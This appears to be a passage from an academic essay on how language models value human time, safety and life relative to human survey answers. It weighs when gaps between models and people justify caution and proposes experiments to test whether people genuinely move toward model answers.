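One side of the dispute treats a large gap as a reason to hold back a model, because the people who pay for safety and live with the danger did not agree to the model's rate and may not notice it. Chen and colleagues calculated that a team using simulated people to decide which group to target would have chosen the wrong group in half of the US cases and most of the international ones. A city that surveyed simulated residents about road safety could likewise spend its budget in the wrong districts. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* also urges caution, after finding that five models tended to set compensation for waiting lower in Asia and South America than national income would predict.

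Others object that human answers are a poor standard for models. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers already want models to be more accurate and more honest than people's preferences would make them, a divergence they call "a feature, not a bug". *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that fitting systems to observed human behaviour passes human biases on to them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that people's preferences can rest on misinformation or adapt to oppressive conditions. For example, a miner who has never had a safe job may ask for little extra pay to do a dangerous one.

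These arguments support some departures from human trade-off rates better than others. Kazeev and Phan want models to resist false beliefs, dishonesty and lawbreaking, but they leave legitimate trade-offs between values to people, such as how much a city pays to prevent a death. Their argument supports a model that corrects drivers who underestimate their risk, but gives little support to one that estimates the risk correctly and values the drivers' lives at a quarter of what the drivers themselves do.

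A gap between a model and people can be judged by whether people move toward the model's answer once they understand the question better. They did so for the size of a risk reduction in the survey that pictured the risk as dots, so a model whose values are already proportional to the risk reduction improves on the ordinary survey. No one has tested the newest models' high values for clean water this way. Researchers could explain the benefits to households and ask again. If the households' values did not change, a family that followed the model's advice would be spending according to the model's priorities rather than its own.

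The explanation must not come from the model, or at least not only from it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted norms. An AI that gave reasons swayed them about as much as a human majority did. People who adopt a model's VSL after reading its argument may therefore be conforming rather than correcting an error. A fair test would give some respondents an argument for a higher figure and others an equally polished argument for a lower one, hide which figure is the model's, and ask everyone again some weeks later. If each group moved toward whatever it had read, the experiment would not settle the dispute.
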